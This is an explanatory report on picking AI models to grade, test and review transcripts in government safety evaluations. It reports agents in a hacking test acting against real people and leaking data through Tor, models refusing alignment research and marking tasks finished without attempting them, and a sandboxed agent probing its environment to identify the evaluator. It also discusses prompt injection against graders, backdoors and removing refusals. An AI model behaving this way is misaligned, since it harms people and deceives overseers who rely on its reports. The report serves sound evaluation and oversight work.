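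Finding rare behaviour in long transcripts by reading them at random takes a lot of time. Suppose a reviewer has cleared 480 transcripts, five of which contain cheating, and each takes four hours to read. Reading a random 50 would take 200 hours and have only a 42% chance of including any of the five. Readers can improve their odds by starting with suspicious runs, such as those in which the agent succeeded in unusually few steps, or solved hard tasks after failing easier ones. They still need a random sample, because suspicious runs alone can't show how often the reviewer misses cheating overall.

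UK AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores. Security monitoring can also reveal misbehaviour. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI discovered this when its monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through Tor, an anonymity network.

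## Keeping control of access, confidential tests and model versions

A supplier can spoil an evaluation even if its model marks every answer fairly. The model may refuse part of the work, and the supplier's servers may keep a copy of a secret test. The supplier may also change the model during the evaluation, or a government may order the supplier to switch the model off.

### Refusals that look like finished work

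The Claude models that declined to help with AISI's own research gave their reasons, but a refusal is harder to spot when the model reports that it has finished the job. In AISI's sabotage tests, models working alone had a tool to signal that they had finished. Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often used this tool without attempting the task. If a model preparing test files for an evaluator did the same, the job log would show the task as completed, and the evaluator might not discover the problem until someone opened the files.

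After two or three reminders, a target would occasionally reconsider whether the task was harmful and start work. Opus 4.1 refused far less often than the two newer Claude models, and GPT-5 showed no similar refusals. The newer Claude models objected most to research such as making a model less inclined to protect itself, and much less to ordinary research such as improving a model's mathematics. An evaluator should therefore try several models on the actual job, because one that readily grades chemistry answers may refuse to edit an alignment test.

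A grader that refuses can also distort a score. Suppose a target complies with 200 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the grader declines to mark 30 of those 200 responses because they are too harmful. If the software records a missing mark as "not compliant", the misuse rate falls from 20% to 17%. If it drops the unmarked responses, the rate is 17.5%. Both figures are too low because the grader skipped the worst responses. The software should count refusals separately and send those responses to a person, who could mark all 30 in two and a half hours.

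A supplier's filter can block a request that the model itself would answer. Anthropic screens traffic to Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and replies, and deliberately sets them to block some harmless hacking-related requests too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the user gets a notice when this happens, and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. If an evaluator uses Fable to mark answers about hacking, Opus could end up marking the ones that look most dangerous, and any bias the evaluator had measured in Fable's marks would not apply to those answers. Software that reads only the mark would miss the notice, so the log should record which model answered each request.

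Usage terms create a similar difficulty, because writing attacks for a government test looks much like writing them for a criminal. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security professionals and another programme for life scientists. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that both give access to Mythos 5.1, a model specialised in those fields. But at launch Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations. It is also unclear whether attacking another company's model counts as defensive work. Before the test, an evaluator needs the supplier's written agreement, which should name the account and the kinds of request the evaluator will send.

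### What the supplier keeps

A grading request contains the question, the marking guide and the tested model's reply. If AISI used Claude to grade an unreleased GPT model, Anthropic's servers would receive a secret test and output from a competitor's unreleased model. AISI lets only named staff know about unreleased models, so it would need to know how long Anthropic keeps the request and who can read it.

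For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule to every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 to version 5.2, the latest of which joined the list on 9 November 2026. Automated systems check the stored text for harmful content. Anthropic then deletes the text unless the law requires it to be kept or it is part of a safety investigation. The safety exception could lead Anthropic to keep evaluators' text for longer, because a biology grader may send hundreds of dangerous questions and answers from one account, and the automated systems look for such material.

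When the rule arrived in June, it overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Customers could not avoid the rule by buying through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which listed Fable 5 as unavailable to those who had not switched on data sharing with the provider.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their "own internal business applications", although Anthropic may withdraw the offer. It is unclear whether grading a rival company's model counts, so an evaluator would need to ask Anthropic. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the permanent replacement, a service that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption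 keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan the data, but they send any warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the cloud company charges for storage. Anthropic planned to introduce the service in phases from autumn 2026.

OpenAI removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, according to its response to the New York Times's demands for data. Customers can apply for zero retention, or for a weaker option that leaves most of their content out of the logs used to detect abuse. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI promised eligible customers that it would not keep prompts or replies after processing them. It also previewed a new monitoring system that requires customers to set up storage they control.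 But OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, so an evaluator has to check the terms again whenever it changes models, even if it stays with the same supplier.

These are terms for business customers, and a government may have negotiated better ones in private. Both companies say they do not train on business customers' data without permission, so a confidential test should not normally end up in a training set. It could still be exposed through a court order, a break-in or a misconfigured account.

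A developer's safety work could also compromise confidential tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that keeping customers' data lets the company research and mitigate jailbreaks. If a government evaluator sends its private jailbreaks through Fable, the logs could help Anthropic block them before the next test, even if nobody at the company intends to cheat.

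An evaluator may reveal more than the contents of the test. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent. Staff put the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and told it to find out how and why it had been deployed there. At first they blocked all connections out of the sandbox except internal channels to language models.

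The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models and used their names to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

AISI was concerned that an agent might pass such details to outside websites and tools during a test. The agent also sends them to its own model, because it gives the model what it has read to get the next step. If a supplier hosts that model, the supplier receives the details. Neutral names for machines, accounts and models would remove the most obvious clues, but AISI warns that an environment stripped of detail can also suggest to the agent that it is in a test.

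### What a leak does to later scores

A leak can make a model look more dangerous or safer, depending on what the test measures. For example, a new model might score 45% from its own knowledge on a secret test of 300 questions about dangerous biology. If it had memorised leaked answers to 60 of the questions, its expected score would rise to 56% (100% on those 60 and 45% on the other 240), and the government would overestimate what the model knows. A leaked marking guide could have the same effect by teaching a model which details earn marks.

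In a test of safeguards, a leak has the opposite effect. For example, Amazon researchers found a way to get past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and have it identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic was right to do this, and it made the model harder to misuse in that particular way. But anyone who retested Fable with only Amazon's technique would measure almost perfect resistance and learn little about unreported attacks. A government's private attack set would become equally uninformative if the developer had already seen it.

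Testing a model on its developer's servers reveals the questions to that developer, whichever grader the evaluator uses. Sending the answers to another company's grader reveals test material to a second company. The evaluator can limit this exposure by recording which company has received which questions and holding back a random selection. It can then test the developer's next model on both the old questions and some of the reserved ones. If the model scores much higher on the old questions, that suggests they leaked.

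This check is fairly crude. With 150 questions in each group and scores near 50%, the gap has to reach about 11 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test also reveals the reserved questions to that developer, so specialists have to keep writing new ones.

### Models that change or disappear

AISI lost access to Opus 4.5 Preview before it had finished its alignment case study. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to judge whether AISI's scaffold or the original Petri looked more like a test, but they used the released Opus 4.5 instead because of "availability issues". The two versions gave very similar results on related measures, so the substitution probably made little difference. But pre-release models are meant to be temporary, so outsiders may never be able to repeat a test that depended on one.

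Publicly released models last longer, though suppliers retire them too. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. That November it also promised to preserve these models' weights, or learned parameters, for at least as long as the company exists. Sixty days is enough time to run an old and a new grader side by side. The preserved weights are less useful to an evaluator because Anthropic did not promise to keep the models available to customers.

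A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An evaluator that used Fable to check agents' code on 10 June and again on 2 July would have recorded the same model both times, although Opus 4.8 might have handled more of the work the second time.

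An evaluator can detect this kind of change by having the grader re-mark a small set of stored answers. Suppose the grader marks 200 answers twice on the first day, and six marks differ between the two runs because the model's output varies slightly. At the end of the test, the grader marks the same answers again. If 18 marks now differ from the first run, the model, its settings or its filters have probably changed. Each run costs about $1.50 at the prices used earlier. The set should include answers about hacking and biology, since the filters react most to those.

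Even with these measures, an old score can't be reproduced once the model is no longer available. But if the evaluator has kept every request, reply, setting and date, an expert can still check the marks years later.

### When a government cuts off access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day, while its other models stayed available. It restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, after what the commerce secretary described as two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Mythos came back more slowly, starting with a set of American organisations.

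The interruption lasted 19 days, longer than the one to two weeks that AISI allows for its first tier of tests. An evaluator that had just chosen Fable as its grader could have missed its deadline. Probably few evaluators had come to depend on a model that was three days old, and there is no public record of whether AISI or CAISI was using it as a tool. The government was concerned about a possible weakness in Fable's safeguards, but the order stopped customers from using the model for any purpose. An evaluator that reports a serious flaw in a model could likewise lose access to that model for its own work.

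In September the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico broke the story on 24 September and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim, also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

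By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model that month. The US government then reversed its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

These reports all concern models that AISI wanted to test, and none says whether the request also affected the models it uses as graders or testers. There is some reason to think it did not, since the request covered new models and Fable 5.1 had been on general sale since 31 August. An evaluator is in a weaker position if it wants to use an unreleased model as a grader, perhaps to match the ability of an unreleased target. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration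 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July companies needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary. A British institute might therefore need US government approval for both the target and the grader.

American evaluators also face political risks. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting the company, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A government that distrusts a supplier could object to any grader the supplier hosts, because the company that runs a model can also change it.

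The designation did not stop CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, from testing Claude. Two months after the Pentagon's decision, a spokesperson described the centre's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI also tested Fable's old and new safeguards during the June suspension. Axios reported that by May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models. It is unknown whether any agency stopped using Claude to grade or run tests. The NSA is the most likely to have done so because it belongs to the Defense Department, but its testing is secret.

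In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's officials were informally reporting to a White House office, as they had recently been asked to do. If the White House is in dispute with a supplier, staff who report to it may find it awkward to keep using that supplier's model, however well it grades.

The best protection against losing access is a backup grading model from another company, checked against the same expert marks before the test begins. After the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether data-handling rules and validation procedures required another review before work moved to a different model. An evaluator that puts off these checks until it loses its grader will have to do them while a developer waits to release its product.

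### Terms a small institute can get

A contract can reduce most of these risks, but the strongest terms go to customers with bargaining power. Anthropic designed its customer-controlled storage with more than 100 organisations, including the largest American banks. It has also promised US government partners early access to important new models, help from its technical staff and a large allocation of computing power. A small institute has little bargaining power because it cannot offer a supplier much revenue or political support.

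| Problem | Term to ask for | What a small institute can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Written permission for the planned tests, with looser filters on a named account | It can apply to a verification programme, but a specially modified model is unlikely |
| Exposure | Zero retention, or storage under the evaluator's own keys with no human review by the supplier | It can apply for either, but approval is not automatic |
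| Change | A fixed model version, notice of changes to the model or its filters, and access until the report is finished | Notice before a public model retires is realistic; notice of every filter change is not |
| Withdrawal | Notice before the supplier ends the service, and time to finish tests already under way | It may get notice of commercial decisions, but no supplier can promise to defy a government order |

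A small institute should bargain hardest for terms that prevent its tests from being exposed. It can rerun a test if the grader refuses, or switch to a backup if it loses access, but it cannot make a leaked test secret again. If it can't get zero retention on the newest model, an older one may be good enough. Anthropic still offers zero retention on earlier Claude models to eligible customers, but only in workspaces (separate areas of an account) that have no access to the Fable and Mythos models. If the older model agrees with the experts almost as well as the newest one, it is the better grader for a secret test.

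## Choosing between rival, open-weight, in-house and human evaluators

A good contract limits how a supplier can affect an evaluation, but an evaluator can do some of the work without a supplier. It can use programs or people for certain jobs, run a downloaded model on its own servers, or train a small grader. Each option has drawbacks in accuracy, secrecy or cost, and a model that marks short answers well may be very bad at attacking a network.

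### Programs and experts

Redesigning a task so that a program can score it is often worthwhile, because such a program favours no company, reveals nothing to a supplier, costs almost nothing to run and will give the same answer in ten years. For example, an evaluator who asks a model to explain how it would convert a command-line tool from one programming language to another needs a grader for the explanation. In PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, the model instead has to do the conversion, and CAISI reports the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

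This doesn't work for everything, since testing a plan for growing a pathogen by carrying it out would be dangerous. Human experts can judge the plan instead. They don't belong to a model family that they might favour, though some may have worked for a developer, and a biologist with a security clearance can keep the test secret. But such experts are scarce, so their time is best spent on the answers that decide the finding, such as the sample used to check a grader and any disputed answers near a safety limit.

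### The target's own family, a rival or several companies

Using a grader from the target's own model family looks worst to outsiders, but it better protects confidentiality. The developer can see the marking guide, and has usually seen the questions already, but no second company learns anything. This can decide the choice when the target is unreleased, because a developer may refuse access if its new model's output would go to a competitor. However, the evaluator could lose access to both the target and the grader in a single dispute with the developer.

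Using a rival's model replaces one conflict of interest with another. If a GPT model grades Claude's safeguards, OpenAI gains from a harsh verdict, just as Anthropic would gain from a lenient one. Any bias is more likely to be accidental than deliberate, since OpenAI could hardly train a widely used model to mark down Claude's unlabelled answers without any customer noticing.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge, gives some idea of the size of a grader's bias. Three graduate annotators checked GPT-5.6 Sol's marks for four models and agreed with at least 90% of the marks for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly too generous to all four. It passed 2.0 percentage points more of its own answers than the annotators did, 1.5 more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 1.4 more of Kimi K3's and 0.9 more of Claude Opus 4.8's. Claude gained least from its rival's grading, but the difference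 of about one point didn't change the ranking.

A panel of graders from several companies reduces favouritism without removing it. The panel costs several times as much as a single grader and reveals the test to every company involved. If one company withdraws, the evaluator can still use the other companies' graders, although the smaller panel may mark differently.

A panel's accuracy depends on which evaluators it includes. *OSReward* (2026) compared 27 models that judged recordings of AI agents operating computers. It used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely pairs of judges agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Pairs from the same family scored 0.731 and pairs from different families scored 0.709, so mixing families added very little variety. The best judges did poorly on the same hard recordings, and the paper concludes that diversity helps only among judges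 of similar accuracy.

Weak graders disagree, but their disagreement isn't useful. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters marked about 280,000 answers and were unanimous on only 22% of them. A majority vote gives a result for most of the rest, but that result deserves little trust. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did. Evaluators have to test a panel on their own task to find out whether its verdicts are reliable.

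### Running an open-weight model on government servers

CAISI has shown that a government evaluator can run a very large model without the developer's help. To test GLM-5.2, it downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and installed them on its own cloud-based servers. It sent no requests to Z.ai or any other company that hosts the model. Z.ai appeared to serve its customers a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory required, so CAISI chose that version.

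A model can run on new hardware but perform badly because of a wrong setting, so CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it got the same scores. It also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it likewise used its own servers and reproduced one of the developer's scores.

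In both cases the downloaded model was the target, but the same servers could run it as a grader. No supplier would then see the questions, add a filter or retire the model, and a government order to the developer could not switch it off. Another institute could repeat the marking years later with the same file. An evaluator could also edit the weights to remove the model's refusals, a technique called abliteration. CAISI mentions abliteration as a way for criminals to misuse open models, but it would also stop a grader from refusing to read dangerous answers. The evaluator would have to check the edited grader again, since the edit might alter its marking too.

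If a regulator runs its evaluator on cloud servers, the hardware usually belongs to an outside company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three have invested in AI developers, and Google also makes frontier models. Encryption and a contract can keep the company from reading the test, but a classified test should run on government hardware.

These advantages begin only when the weights are public. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

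A small institute can host small graders cheaply. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) ran five open-weight graders, one at a time, on 24 GB graphics cards by storing each parameter in 4 bits. The strongest open models need a server with at least 20 times as much memory.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about three to ten months. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of two months. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similarly at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

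The newest estimate of the gap is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index of many benchmarks and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

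The choice of tests explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, even unintentionally, and CAISI's suite includes private tests. A government's own questions are private too, so the larger figures are probably the better guide. Governments also test unreleased models, so the gap between an open grader and the model it grades is larger than any of these estimates.

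### Whether a grader has to match its target

A grader with a good marking guide can be much weaker than the model it evaluates, because comparing an answer with a guide is easier than producing the answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave open models with at most 9 billion parameters a reference answer to consult. On a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges, their accuracy rose from 56.8%, not much better than guessing, to 72.7%. A grader that is wrong more than a quarter of the time still isn't good enough for a safety test.

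A grader's size hardly matters on simpler material. *ListQA* (2026) tests whether models can recall lists of facts. Its usual grader is gpt-oss-120b, but a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters gave nearly the same scores to 9,045 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. This comparison did not include human graders, so the two models could share mistakes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) warns against trusting a local grader because it gives the same marks every time.

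Without a guide, the grader has to work out whether an unfamiliar answer is right, and then a gap of several months matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate, a possible remedy in which stronger models argue before a weaker judge. But the debaters would have to be frontier models, so an evaluator that used debate would again depend on the large suppliers.

Tester models need more ability than graders do, because a weak tester finds fewer faults. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, that difference implies DeepSeek would solve it about 7% of the time. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Attacking a network differs from attacking another model, but both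 require long sequences of good decisions.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is widest on very long tasks. Amazon (2026) reported that its open-weight model, Ergo, scored 86.2 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 84.4. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Fable scored 72.6. The second result is quite convincing because Amazon had good reason to choose tests that favored its own model.

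Reviewing transcripts seems to fall between grading and testing. The best open judges in *OSReward* were nearly as good as the best closed ones at judging whether an agent had completed its task. Looking for sabotage in a 60,000-word transcript is harder, and an evaluator would need transcripts with planted sabotage to learn whether an open model can do it.

### Chinese models and the Western alternatives

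Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). One French model, Mistral Large 3, also ranked above it. Many Chinese models have permissive licences that let governments download, alter and use them.

A downloaded Chinese model cannot send a secret test to Beijing by itself, because its weights are only a file of numbers. The surrounding software could leak the test, particularly if the model works as an agent with internet access, but using a server with no outside connections removes most of that risk. A backdoor is harder to rule out. The developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could make the model grade differently when a certain phrase appears, and ordinary checks would miss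 this unless they happened to include the phrase. American models could have backdoors too, but a British or American evaluator will worry more about a developer under Chinese jurisdiction.

A more ordinary weakness is that some open models are easier to hijack. NIST reported in 2025 that, in CAISI's tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. A grader with this weakness may give full marks to an answer that contains the sentence "This reply meets every criterion". GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models, so the problem varies from model to model. An evaluator can measure it by adding such sentences to some answers that experts have already failed.

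Grading political responses is the worst use of a Chinese model, given that DeepSeek's models repeated so many of the Communist Party's claims. A panel of Western models may not give a clear answer either. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used open models from Google, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere to score about 22,900 politically loaded responses. Pairs of graders agreed only 61–72% of the time on whether a response was for, against or neutral. Human experts should make the final judgment on political questions.

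An American evaluator would also find a Chinese grader hard to defend in public. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when he announced the centre's first DeepSeek report.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may also be less useful for writing cyberattacks than its general ability suggests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights and says this reduced the model's hacking skills.

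The strongest Western alternative is now Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. It handles only text, and its download is 626 GB to 2.22 TB, depending on precision, according to TrustList's *Ergo* (2026). Amazon wrote its own licence, so an evaluator's lawyers would need to read it. Ergo runs on standard software, but Amazon optimised it for its own chips. It is unclear how easily others can host it, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Mistral Large 4 is a European option, but it trails Ergo on most of the tests Amazon published. NVIDIA (2026) also announced new open models in December.

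None of this is fully free of the commercial ties among AI companies. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. An outsider would want to know this before accepting Ergo's marks for a Claude model. But neither investor can change the weights once the evaluator has downloaded them, and anyone can test the same weights for bias.

### Bias that comes with the weights

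Running a model privately doesn't remove what it learned in training. Developers often train models on the output of stronger ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and American agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks. In a reply included in She Zongming's column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), a Moonshot representative denied that K3 copied existing models and attributed its gains to original architecture.

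Whether the accusation is true matters to an evaluator because graders may overrate text that is predictable to them. If they do, a Chinese model that learned from Claude's answers could give Claude overly high marks, despite having no commercial link to Anthropic. None of the published experiments tested this directly. Evaluators could find out by doing the usual check against experts' marks separately for each target.

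Specialised graders can inherit bias more directly. Prometheus, an early open model for grading, was trained on feedback written by GPT-4. A government that trained its own grader on a commercial model's marks would reproduce that model's preferences on its own servers, where outsiders would find them harder to notice.

### What a government can build itself

Governments have enough computing power to train a decent model, but not one that could compete with frontier models. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. In 2023 the government promised AISI priority access to the national network that includes it. The European Commission could use Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany with roughly 24,000 of the same chips. Both machines also serve many other researchers.

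Switzerland has gone furthest with a public model. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so this one needed

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

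If each chip in Isambard-AI performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the whole machine could repeat that training in about a month. A model that needed 100 times as much computation, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, would take it nine years.

Apertus is far less capable than current frontier models, so it would make a poor tester. It is attractive as a grader because its developers published its training data and code, which lets an evaluator check how much of another company's output it was trained on. This check is impossible with most open-weight models.

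Fine-tuning a grader is a much smaller job. If an evaluator trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on 2,000 marked answers of 1,300 tokens each, going through them three times, the same formula gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or less than 20 minutes on one chip. AISI evidently has the skills, since the agent in its sandbox experiment found a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models. Marking the answers would take much longer. At five minutes an answer, experts would need 167 hours to produce the 2,000 examples, and would then have to mark more to check the result.

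A small specialised grader can be very accurate at its own task. HarmBench's grader, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to recognise compliance with harmful requests, agreed with people about 93% of the time, compared with about 88% for GPT-4. The 9-billion-parameter grader trained for *OSReward* matched the average closed model and beat every untrained open-weight judge in the study. But research cited in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* found that fine-tuned graders could do well in particular settings without being a general substitute for a model like GPT-4.

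An in-house grader keeps tests private, and no outside supplier can withdraw it without warning. But one institution then controls the questions, the marking guide and the grader, so outsiders may not notice if its idea of what counts as dangerous is peculiar. Publishing the grader's weights would let others check for this, but it would also let developers train their models to score well with that grader. Sharing the weights only with another government's institute is safer.

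### The cost of grading 50,000 answers

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 answers to grade from each of ten targets. As in the earlier examples, the grader reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300 for each answer, so it reads 50 million tokens and writes 15 million in total. Some models reason at length before giving a mark, so the table also shows the cost if the grader writes 3,000 tokens for each answer.

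Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Amazon charges $1 per million read and $3 per million written to run Ergo, according to TrustList. The estimate for rented hardware is based on a server with eight H200 chips, which has enough memory for the smallest version of Ergo. It uses a rent of $4 an hour per chip and a speed of 1,000 tokens written per second across all requests. Both figures are guesses, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Experts take five minutes per answer and cost $100 an hour.

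| Method | 300 tokens written per answer | 3,000 tokens written per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, list price | $500 | $3,200 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol, hosted | $250 | $1,600 |
| Ergo, hosted by Amazon | $95 | $500 |
| Ergo on a rented server, running time only | $133 | $1,333 |
| Human experts | $417,000 | Not applicable |

Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, as its *Claude Model Pricing* shows for Opus 5, so the Claude figures could fall to $250 and $1,600 if the work can wait. Setting up the rented server would add $768 for a day's rental for installation and tests, and $1,600 for two days of an engineer's time at the experts' rate, bringing the first run to about $2,500. Leaving the server on for a month would cost $23,000, so an institute that grades only occasionally should rent by the hour.

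At this scale, an evaluator would therefore self-host for secrecy and control rather than to save money, and $2,500 is a modest price for both.

Checking the grader costs much more than running it. Experts would need 267 hours to mark 320 answers from each of the ten targets, at a cost of $26,700, more than 50 times the price of the short verdicts from Opus. A grader that disagrees with the experts on 5% of answers instead of 10% needs only about half as many labels for the same precision, which would save around $13,000. The most accurate grader that meets the secrecy requirements is therefore usually the cheapest overall.

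### Matching the option to the role

These recommendations assume the evaluator has access to at least one rented server and a few experts. The main condition is usually that the preferred model passes a check on the actual task. If a developer won't let a competitor see its unreleased model's output, the evaluator should rely more on self-hosted models.

| Role | Recommended option | What would change the choice |
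|---|---|---|
| Scoring tasks with a definite result | A program | Agents can satisfy the program without doing the task, in which case add transcript review |
| Grading answers against a detailed guide | A self-hosted open-weight model whose maker has no target in the test | A hosted model agrees with experts much more often, and its supplier accepts zero retention |
| Grading the same secret test year after year | An in-house grader, fine-tuned for that test | The questions or the style of the answers change too much for the old training examples |
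| Judging real-world danger or political content | Human experts, with a panel of models to sort the answers | The panel matches the experts closely for every target |
| Running long tests or playing the user | The strongest hosted model from a company without a target in the test, plus a second from another maker | The target's output must stay secret from competitors, in which case use its developer's own model and a self-hosted one |
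| Writing private attacks | A self-hosted open-weight model with its refusals removed | It misses known weaknesses that a hosted model finds |
| Reviewing transcripts | Two self-hosted models of similar accuracy from different makers | They miss planted cases that a hosted model catches |
| Providing the marks that check a grader | Human experts | A physical or computer test can settle the answer |

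## Reporting which models were used and who checks the evaluator

Outsiders can't give an evaluator credit for choosing its grader carefully, checking it against experts or correcting the scores unless they can see that work. CAISI may have done all of this for the unnamed graders in its GLM-5.2 report, but readers can't tell.

The report should state each model's role, developer and exact version, as well as who paid for it and on what terms, so that readers can judge whether a finding is independent. It should give the grader's agreement with expert marks separately for each model evaluated, because an average can hide favouritism towards one of them. Repeating the grading with another company's model shows how much the finding depends on the first grader. The report should also state what any model supplier may do with the text it received, and list what the evaluator has withheld so that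 readers can distinguish deliberate omissions from oversights.

### What current standards ask for

American guidance on this is still a draft. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, dated 30 January 2026, CAISI asked for comments by 31 March on the first public version of AI 800-2, a guide to automated tests of language models. As of early December, NIST had not listed a final version among CAISI's publications. The draft is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

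The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, built on that draft in July 2026 with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators compare a model grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample and check the grader for bias. They should do the same kind of human check on models that scan transcripts. They should also keep both the grader's and the target's logs, and record the model version, provider and settings.

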